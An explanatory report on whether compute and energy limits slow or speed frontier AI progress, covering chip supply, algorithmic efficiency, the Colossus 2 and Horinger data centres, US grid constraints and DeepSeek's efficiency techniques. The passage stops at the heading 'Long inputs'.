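# Whether compute and energy limits slow or accelerate frontier AI progress

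## What compute and energy limits are, and how they could slow or speed progress

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the computing work of training, testing and running a model, or the hardware that can do that work. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes around 10^26 FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. For the past decade, developers have improved their models largely by using more compute each year, and partly by finding methods that use compute more efficiently.

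Frontier AI developers cannot buy as much compute as they want. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that leaders at most of the major AI companies have publicly said this about chips. In some places, electricity or finished data centres run short before chips do. It is not obvious that these shortages slow frontier progress, because a developer short of compute has a strong reason to use it better, and competitors with far more hardware can copy whatever it finds.

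### From electricity to compute

A data centre turns electrical power into arithmetic, and four quantities fix how much arithmetic a job gets:

compute = power reaching the chips × chip efficiency × utilisation × time

Chip efficiency here means the number of operations a chip performs per joule of energy at full speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the software achieves.

For example, suppose a site draws 100 megawatts. The AI chips use only about 40% of that power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*; the rest goes to other equipment, cooling and losses. That leaves 40 megawatts, enough for 40,000 chips at 1,000 watts each. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the software keeps it at 30% of that speed, the site performs 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. In 90 days it performs about 9 × 10^25, roughly enough for one frontier training run. Halving any of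 the four factors halves the result.

Each factor has its own limit. Power depends on grid connections, which developers have had to wait for, so many have installed gas turbines on site instead. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with hardware, so an operator who can pay for the chips can usually pay for the electricity. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel names logic chips, memory and power as the constraints, and he also does not expect power to be the problem in the United States. Chip production may be harder to expand. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced chips, three companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most complex machines that TSMC and the memory makers use. Output grows only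 as fast as the slowest of these. Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025.

The other factors give developers some slack. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a fixed power supply yields more compute over time. OpenAI's data centres grew about 9.5-fold in two years, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the growth in their computing power over the same period at about 17-fold, and newer chips account for the difference. Developers have also made training runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. But Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and on the current trend frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

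A lab then divides its compute among several uses. Training compute produces a particular model, experimental compute tests ideas before the lab commits to them, and inference compute runs finished models for customers or the lab's own researchers. The final training run uses a small part of the hardware, though it gets most of the public attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. At the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and development and inference. If the 2024 proportion still held, about a twentieth of the company's compute went into the final training of released models.

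(These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during long training runs, so the shares of operations performed would look different.)

A lab that cannot get enough chips can shrink its next model, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, and these choices affect the pace of progress quite differently.

### How much compute there is

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI measures the world's supply of AI compute in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip model's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, then multiplies the result by the number of those chips.

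Sales of AI computing power are still growing fast, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had set off a rush of orders, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

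Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. It also found that the total stock roughly tripled during 2025. If factories shipped the same quantity every quarter, the installed total would still rise for years, though by a smaller percentage each time. So in the present debate, a "limit" on compute nearly always means slower growth rather than less compute than the year before.

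Peak compute also understates what newer chips add for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent's chips must hold and move large amounts of text that the model has already processed, so memory and the links between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for this kind of inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold growth. The comparison covers all chips sold to date and runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied about 73% of the agentic capacity but only half of the peak compute.

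Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the whole stock. Moving from Nvidia's older H200 to the Blackwell-generation GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, but the next upgrade should raise it only about 2.2-fold. The index also measures theoretical capacity, which can exceed actual performance. In a check with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the calculated figure.

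The world's supply of compute does not yet directly limit the frontier labs. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so each could grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. OpenAI quadrupled its compute while the global stock tripled. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, if two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, they hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as factories add to the world's supply.

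### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Physical compute is half of the account. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches an older one's score with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient, and researchers call that factor of three its compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute combines the two:

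effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

A lab that spends 10^25 FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the reference method has 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, the amount the reference method would need for the same result. Growth rates multiply in the same way. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, effective compute is relative to a chosen test of performance. It does not measure capability itself, so a model with twelve times the effective compute is better but not necessarily twelve times as capable.

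How fast efficiency improves is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to past systems and found that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 by tracking the cheapest model to match each level of capability and counting the gains from later stages of training. This estimate measures how fast developers catch up to existing capabilities, which may differ from how fast the frontier advances. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

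A deeper problem with treating efficiency as a single number is that an innovation's savings can depend on the size of the model. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that an innovation might cut the compute needed to train a tiny model by a factor of two and an enormous one by a factor of ten. Where that happens, compute and efficiency are not independent terms in the identity, and a lab that loses compute also loses some efficiency.

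### Three possible answers

If a lab's physical compute grows 4-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, its effective compute grows 12-fold. These figures are illustrative but plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. If a shortage then cuts the growth of physical compute to 2-fold a year, the growth of effective compute will depend on whether algorithmic efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, speeds up or slows down.

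| What happens | Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Time to gain a factor of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 4× | 3× | 12× | 12 months |
| Shortage; efficiency growth unchanged | 2× | 3× | 6× | about 17 months |
| Shortage; efficiency growth falls in proportion | 2× | about 1.7× | about 3.5× | 24 months |
| Shortage; efficiency makes up the loss | 2× | 6× | 12× | 12 months |

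"In proportion" refers to the number of doublings per year. Growing 4-fold a year means doubling twice, and growing 2-fold means doubling once, so the shortage halves the pace. If the pace of efficiency gains also halves, 3-fold annual growth falls to about 1.7-fold, the square root of three.

On the simplest view, limits reduce compute without affecting the rest of research, so progress slows to the 6-fold rate. This requires that efficiency gains come mostly from people's ideas and from tests that need little compute. In economic terms, it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input to research, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. If it is high, researchers short of chips can think harder and test less with little loss of progress.

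A more pessimistic view is that compute limits slow progress both directly and by making efficiency gains harder to discover, since researchers need compute to find them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest gains in language models showed their value only at scale. One example is multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that cuts the memory a model needs when it refers back to earlier text. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. A lab without much hardware could easily have discarded it. Josephson concludes that hardware restrictions will slow the search for such methods but not stop progress.

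The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer labs can afford runs near frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can get. That reply seems fair, but it also partly supports Davidson, because if medium-sized experiments are enough, only a severe shortage would stop them. Josephson's tests cannot show how severe it would have to be, because they used a model of only 165 million parameters and relied on the published literature to classify the larger advances.

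Optimists expect limits to prompt enough efficiency work to make up for the lost compute, or more than make up for it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a plausible mechanism: labs with little compute have reason to gamble on unusual designs, while a lab with an enormous training run has more to lose if a gamble fails. But to restore 12-fold growth, efficiency would have to double about every 4.6 months instead of every 7.6, and researchers would have less compute for the experiments needed to achieve this. Labs with more compute also want efficiency, since every gain multiplies a larger budget. Epoch AI doubts that labs with a tenth of the frontier's compute can close the gap through cleverer research, copying, or training on stronger models' outputs, though it says the last of these may narrow the gap several-fold.

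### Comparisons that are easy to confuse

That conclusion applies to the constrained lab, but the effect on the frontier may be different. An efficiency gain has an access effect, which lets labs with less compute reach a given capability, and a performance effect, which lets a lab reach higher capability with the compute it already has. If a lab under export controls found a way to halve its training costs and published it, a rival with ten times the hardware might adopt the method within months. The constrained lab would still have a tenth of the rival's compute, and might be worse off than if it had never faced the controls, but the frontier would have moved faster. Evidence that scarcity made one lab inventive therefore doesn't show whether scarcity slowed that lab or any other.

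A single gain in efficiency also cannot offset a lasting slowdown in compute growth. In the example, the shortfall is a factor of two after the first year, four after the second and eight after the third. One discovery that doubles efficiency, on top of the usual progress, cancels the first year's loss but not the losses that follow. Offsetting those takes a continuing series of extra discoveries, and one celebrated model is weak evidence that these are occurring.

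To judge how compute limits affect progress, we would need to know how far the same researchers would have got, over the same months, with more chips. Nobody can observe this directly, and it is hard to infer from progress before and after a slowdown in chip supply. Growth in chip supply fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards, and models kept improving quickly. But other things changed in the same years. For example, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived and brought an unusually large gain in efficiency. The continued improvement therefore doesn't show that the slowdown did no harm, or that it helped.

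## Colossus 2 and Horinger: a power limit and a chip limit

American AI developers can buy the best chips but may wait years for a grid connection, while in China electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce. After touring China's AI hubs in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that people everywhere treated the energy supply as a given, Fortune (2025) reported.

We can compare the two shortages through one large data centre in each country. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX's AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use it. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger* estimate the size of each site from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures.

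| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,175 | about 476 |
| Main chips | Nvidia B200 and B300 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Time from land clearing to this size | under 16 months | about 34 months |
| Projected IT power | 1,531 MW in early 2027 | 351 MW in early 2028 |

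Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. By November, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic had slightly more power, 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The difference is well within the margin of error, since about a fifth of these power estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

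According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity because it has 5.6 times as much power and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt.

The 2.5 ratio is probably more reliable than the estimates behind it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a November 2026 revision that cut the estimates for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents and from 184 to 170 MW. Both fell by similar proportions, so capacity per megawatt barely changed. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* also cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as their Chinese rivals.

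Suppose Huawei gave Horinger as much power as Colossus 2 and filled it with the same chips it uses now. It would have about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 41% of Colossus 2's capacity. To match Colossus 2, it would need about 2.3 GW. China could find that much electricity. It connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to figures in the Delaware Valley Journal. (Most of this was wind and solar, which produce well below their rated capacity on average.)

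The chips would be much harder to get. An Ascend 910C performs about 76% as much arithmetic as an H100, so the enlarged site would need nearly 1.5 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than Colossus 2 already holds. At Horinger's efficiency, Huawei's whole output for the year would run on about 1.8 GW.

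Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China can make up for weak chips by using more of them. He said on a podcast in April 2026 that AI is a parallel computing problem, so China could connect four or ten times as many chips when energy is free. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes fewer AI chips than the United States, and worse ones. This seems to me to answer Huang's point about energy, because cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run but doesn't increase the supply of chips.

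Horinger seems to have spare power. Xataka reports that the site's substation can deliver 304 MW, far more than the computing equipment now uses. In its projection for the site, Epoch AI also assumes that chips fill only about 76% of the rack space, based on a reported occupancy rate for the area.

### Why Huawei cannot make enough compute

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC can print finer features with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead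 of the West on compute* that fewer than half of the chips SMIC made at this level of technology worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

Defects matter most for large pieces of silicon, called dies. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with their area:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% good dies for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% for an AI chip of 800 square millimetres. The lower yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950. At the defect density in the example, that change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, although smaller dies also do less arithmetic.

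Memory is the tightest constraint now. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and the remaining 750,000 will use a slower type of memory that is easier to get. Chips with this slower memory are better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the reply.

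The finished chips are also weak. The Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia will also make about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

A building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 will probably use Ascend 950s, and Epoch AI projects that the whole site's capacity per megawatt will then fall to about 400 H100-equivalents. Part of that fall comes from how Epoch AI measures capacity, because the older 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic and is rated by its 16-bit speed instead.

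Over the next two years, the main constraint should shift from memory to the chips themselves. Epoch AI breaks down the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that can use only Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute produced | about 200× | about 100× |

So Huawei's output would reach only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. The 2026 figure is higher, at nearly 4%, because it includes chips with foreign memory and chips without HBM. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share would double between 2026 and 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, which Epoch AI thinks implausible, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might produce 12 to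 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Huawei now aims for 28 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second with the Ascend 980 in 2029. Nvidia's Rubin, due in late 2026, should reach 35 × 10^15 in training. This fits Epoch AI's view that Huawei will trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company cannot meet demand even within China.

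Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process this way by 2031, without the machines that such a process requires. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Large AI chips will be much harder to stack. At the defect density in the earlier example, half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The first AI chip with LogicFolding should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack layers made with a much finer process.

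Chinese developers can also use chips that Huawei did not make. An October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including a million through foreign cloud services, and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 65% of the 2027 total would be American-designed. In April 2026, ChinaTalk published a lower estimate of 2.5 to 2.8 million.

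The same study finds that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold gap equals about 21 months of growth. The comparison is rough because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much one lab can put into one model. Still, it suggests that Chinese labs are much less far behind than the hardware gap would imply. The study names distillation as a major reason, and some labs also design their models around the chips they have.

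### What limits power in the United States

*Why American data centers can’t plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to connect them. Before a large user or power plant joins the grid, the operator simulates peak demand to find which lines and transformers would overload. The applicant then learns what the upgrades would cost and decides whether to go ahead. If it withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for projects behind it in the queue.

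The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres join a separate queue that works in a similar way. In Texas, data centres awaiting connection in October 2025 had asked for 143.5 GW, while the state's main grid has never delivered more than 85.9 GW to all its users combined. Much of this demand isn't real, because some developers apply before they have customers or request connections for the same project in several places. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they made since 2000, but speculative and duplicate requests still delay other projects.

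Some regions are also short of generating capacity. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future capacity to cover its projected demand, and the Texas grid operator expects a shortfall in summer 2028. The Institute for Progress describes ten-year delays in permitting transmission lines and connecting new plants. But a developer can build a data centre in about a year, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*.

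Data centres also give their neighbours reasons to object. 404 Media reports that when one disconnected from the PJM grid, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. According to a Heatmap headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!, moratoria on new data centres have led to lawsuits that call them unconstitutional. A local moratorium can stop a project, but a developer with money can often build elsewhere, so it may do little to slow frontier AI progress unless many places adopt one.

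### Ways round the grid

The most common way round the queue is to burn gas on site. xAI's first Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) cites press coverage that xAI faced a lawsuit in June 2025 for running turbines without permits. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been to get faster approval.

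Other developers plan to do the same on a larger scale. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced campuses that would each need over 100 MW. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts, which developers plan to power with their own off-grid systems. Works in Progress describes off-grid power as a stopgap, because the grid is more reliable and usually cheaper.

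The extra cost is modest next to the cost of the data centre. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a 1 GW data centre at about $30 billion, including $20 billion of chips, and a gas plant big enough to run it at about $3.5 billion. If the chips are useful for five years, a 1 GW site without power wastes about $330 million of chips a month, so the gas plant pays for itself if it lets the site open 11 months earlier. This estimate leaves out the cost of fuel, but it also leaves out the income the site would earn.

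A developer can also spread a training run over several sites, each with its own power connection. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, says developers have shown they can synchronise data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading a run out helps when no single location has enough power, but it does not reduce the total power the run needs.

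Flexible demand makes better use of the existing grid. Grid operators plan for peaks that last only a few hours a year, and in 2024, 42% of the capacity in Texas sat idle half the time. Texas connects power plants sooner if they agree to switch off when the lines are full. A data centre could likewise connect sooner by agreeing to pause its work, or run on its own generators, at peak times. If it shut down for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 1% of its computing time, which seems small compared with the benefit of opening even a few months early. However, not every job can stop at short notice, and a service that answers customers would have to move their requests to another site.

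### How fast the need for power is growing

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the largest data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Computing capacity per unit of power has therefore grown about 40% a year, which is also how fast leading chips have become more energy-efficient.

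The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW. That is only about twice what New Carlisle has now, so growth would slow under current plans. But Epoch AI's list includes only projects already under construction, and the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a bigger one could still appear by 2028.

Individual training runs will need much more power too. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI put the largest runs at 100 to 150 MW and projected 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and over 4 GW by 2030. They started from the growth of training compute, then divided by improvements in hardware efficiency and by growth in the length of runs, since a longer run needs less power at any one time. For example, if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency improves by 40% and runs get 15% longer, power must grow by:

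4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6-fold a year

Epoch AI's range of 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold puts the largest runs in 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. The forecast does not model whether anyone can supply this much power. It also assumes that labs will respond to limits on run length by building bigger clusters, but they might instead accept slower growth in compute.

Forecasts of total demand differ more. EPRI estimated that American AI data centres had 5 GW of capacity in mid-2025 and might exceed 50 GW by 2030. Anthropic expected the country to need at least 50 GW by 2028. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) stand by an earlier forecast of over 28 GW in 2026. EPRI's starting figure now looks low, because Epoch AI later put worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If the United States had half of that, as the projection assumes, it had about 15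 GW.

### Is power the binding limit?

Many AI company leaders say that power holds them back. Works in Progress quotes Huang's prediction that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At Colossus 2's efficiency, these would need roughly 20 GW, nearly half the generating capacity that the United States connected in 2024. Some of the chips will go abroad, and the newest ones should need less power, but this is still a serious demand on a grid that barely grew for two decades.

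I don't think it follows that power determines how fast data centers get built. SpaceXAI brought 946 MW online within 16 months of clearing the land, where the grid could not have supplied that much power in time. Huawei took more than twice as long to reach 170 MW in a country with abundant electricity. Local factors may explain some of the difference, but if electricity were the main constraint on both companies, we would expect Huawei to have built faster.

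The computing capacity of the largest sites has grown 3.3-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. This is despite the fact that a power shortage should affect the largest sites most, because they need so much power in one place. The biggest frontier labs have so far found ways to power their chips. Smaller developers may well be having a harder time, because the companies that build the largest sites can outbid them for turbines and chips.

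Chip supply is tight even for Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because memory is scarce and expensive. A developer can open a data center sooner by paying more for a gas plant, but no developer can quickly add a memory factory. Chips therefore look like the harder limit over the next year or two, although a data center needs both chips and power, and the balance could change if memory production catches up.

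Delays slow the growth rate of compute only if each generation of sites waits longer than the last. If every new site opens six months late, the frontier labs stay six months behind where they would have been, but their compute grows at the same rate. Connection times for American power plants lengthened between 2005 and 2023. On-site gas has kept delays from lengthening in the same way for the largest data centres, at least up to about a gigawatt.

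## DeepSeek: designing models for scarce chips

A developer that cannot buy enough good chips can still try to get more out of the ones it has. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou backed by its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, is a good case study because it publishes its models with long technical reports on how they work. Between its V2 model in 2024 and V4 in 2026, its engineers found ways to reduce arithmetic, memory use and traffic between chips.

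### Using a few experts at a time

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A "dense" model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, on every token. DeepSeek reduces the arithmetic with a mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router scores them for each token. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, along with one shared expert that processes every token. V3 therefore uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

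A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If all 671 billion parameters had been active, training V3 would have taken 6.0 × 10^25 operations, about 18 times as many. This ratio overstates the saving, because a dense model would not need 671 billion parameters to match V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) gives a fairer comparison. V3 takes about 250 billion operations per training token, while Meta's dense LLaMA 405B takes 2,448 billion and Alibaba's smaller Qwen 72B takes 394 billion. V3 performed at least as well as these models, so it cut compute per token by a factor of between 1.6 and 10.

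The design only works well if work is spread evenly across the experts. They run on different chips, so one overloaded expert can delay the others. Developers usually penalised imbalance during training, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

DeepSeek has since made its models sparser. V2 used 9% of its parameters on each token, V3 used 5.5%, and the larger version of V4 uses 3%. The V4 figures below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the compute estimates use the same rule as before.

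| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The compute used for DeepSeek's largest training run grew about threefold in 16 months, or 2.3-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so DeepSeek was falling further behind in compute.

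### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the main stage took less than two months. The whole run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure helped set off a fall in technology shares in January 2025.

The V3 report's count of chip-hours covers only the final training run. The report says the count excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and presumably the development of the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in the last stage of V3's training.

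V3's final training run cost $5.6 million. If that run took the same share of development compute as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax (12% to 23%), DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $45 million on compute to develop V3. That is still cheap for a model comparable to GPT-4o, but a rival could not have produced V3 from scratch for the cost of the final run alone.

### Memory, precision and slow links

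A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its parameters in memory, including the idle ones, so it saves arithmetic but not memory. Long conversations also need a lot of memory. To write a new token, a model uses information from the earlier ones in a step called attention. It stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the new one, and a value, which carries its content. The model has many attention heads that run in parallel, and each normally needs its own keys and values. The stored keys and values for all the heads make up the key-value cache.

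V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list:

stored list = compression matrix × token
keys and values = expansion matrices × stored list

The model learns these matrices during training, so the short list keeps most of what attention needs. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for LLaMA 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 9 gigabytes instead of 66. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so a text that long would take up most of it with the LLaMA model.

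An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and a chip can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast during training. But eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so if software scales a large table of numbers to fit its biggest entry, many small entries round to zero. DeepSeek scales small groups of numbers separately, so an outlier affects only its own group. For the data passing through the model, each group contains 128 numbers.

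The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. It also keeps the most sensitive operations, including attention, at higher precision. On two smaller test models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

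The H800's slow links were a more unusual problem. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. It does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but Zhao and colleagues report that the links between chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. This slows mixture-of-experts models because each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts. For V3, moving the data took about as long as the computing, so a chip that did one after the other would have spent about half its time waiting.

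DeepSeek's solution, DualPipe, had each chip compute on one batch while it sent and received another. The router also chose each token's experts from at most four machines. Each of those machines received one copy of the token over the slow network and passed it on through its faster internal links. However, up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled traffic instead of doing arithmetic.

For V4, DeepSeek divided the work more finely, so a chip can start on one group of experts while data for the next is still arriving. This made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a strong baseline that did not overlap computation with data transfer, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek calculated that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. Above that level, faster links bring little benefit.

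### Long inputs

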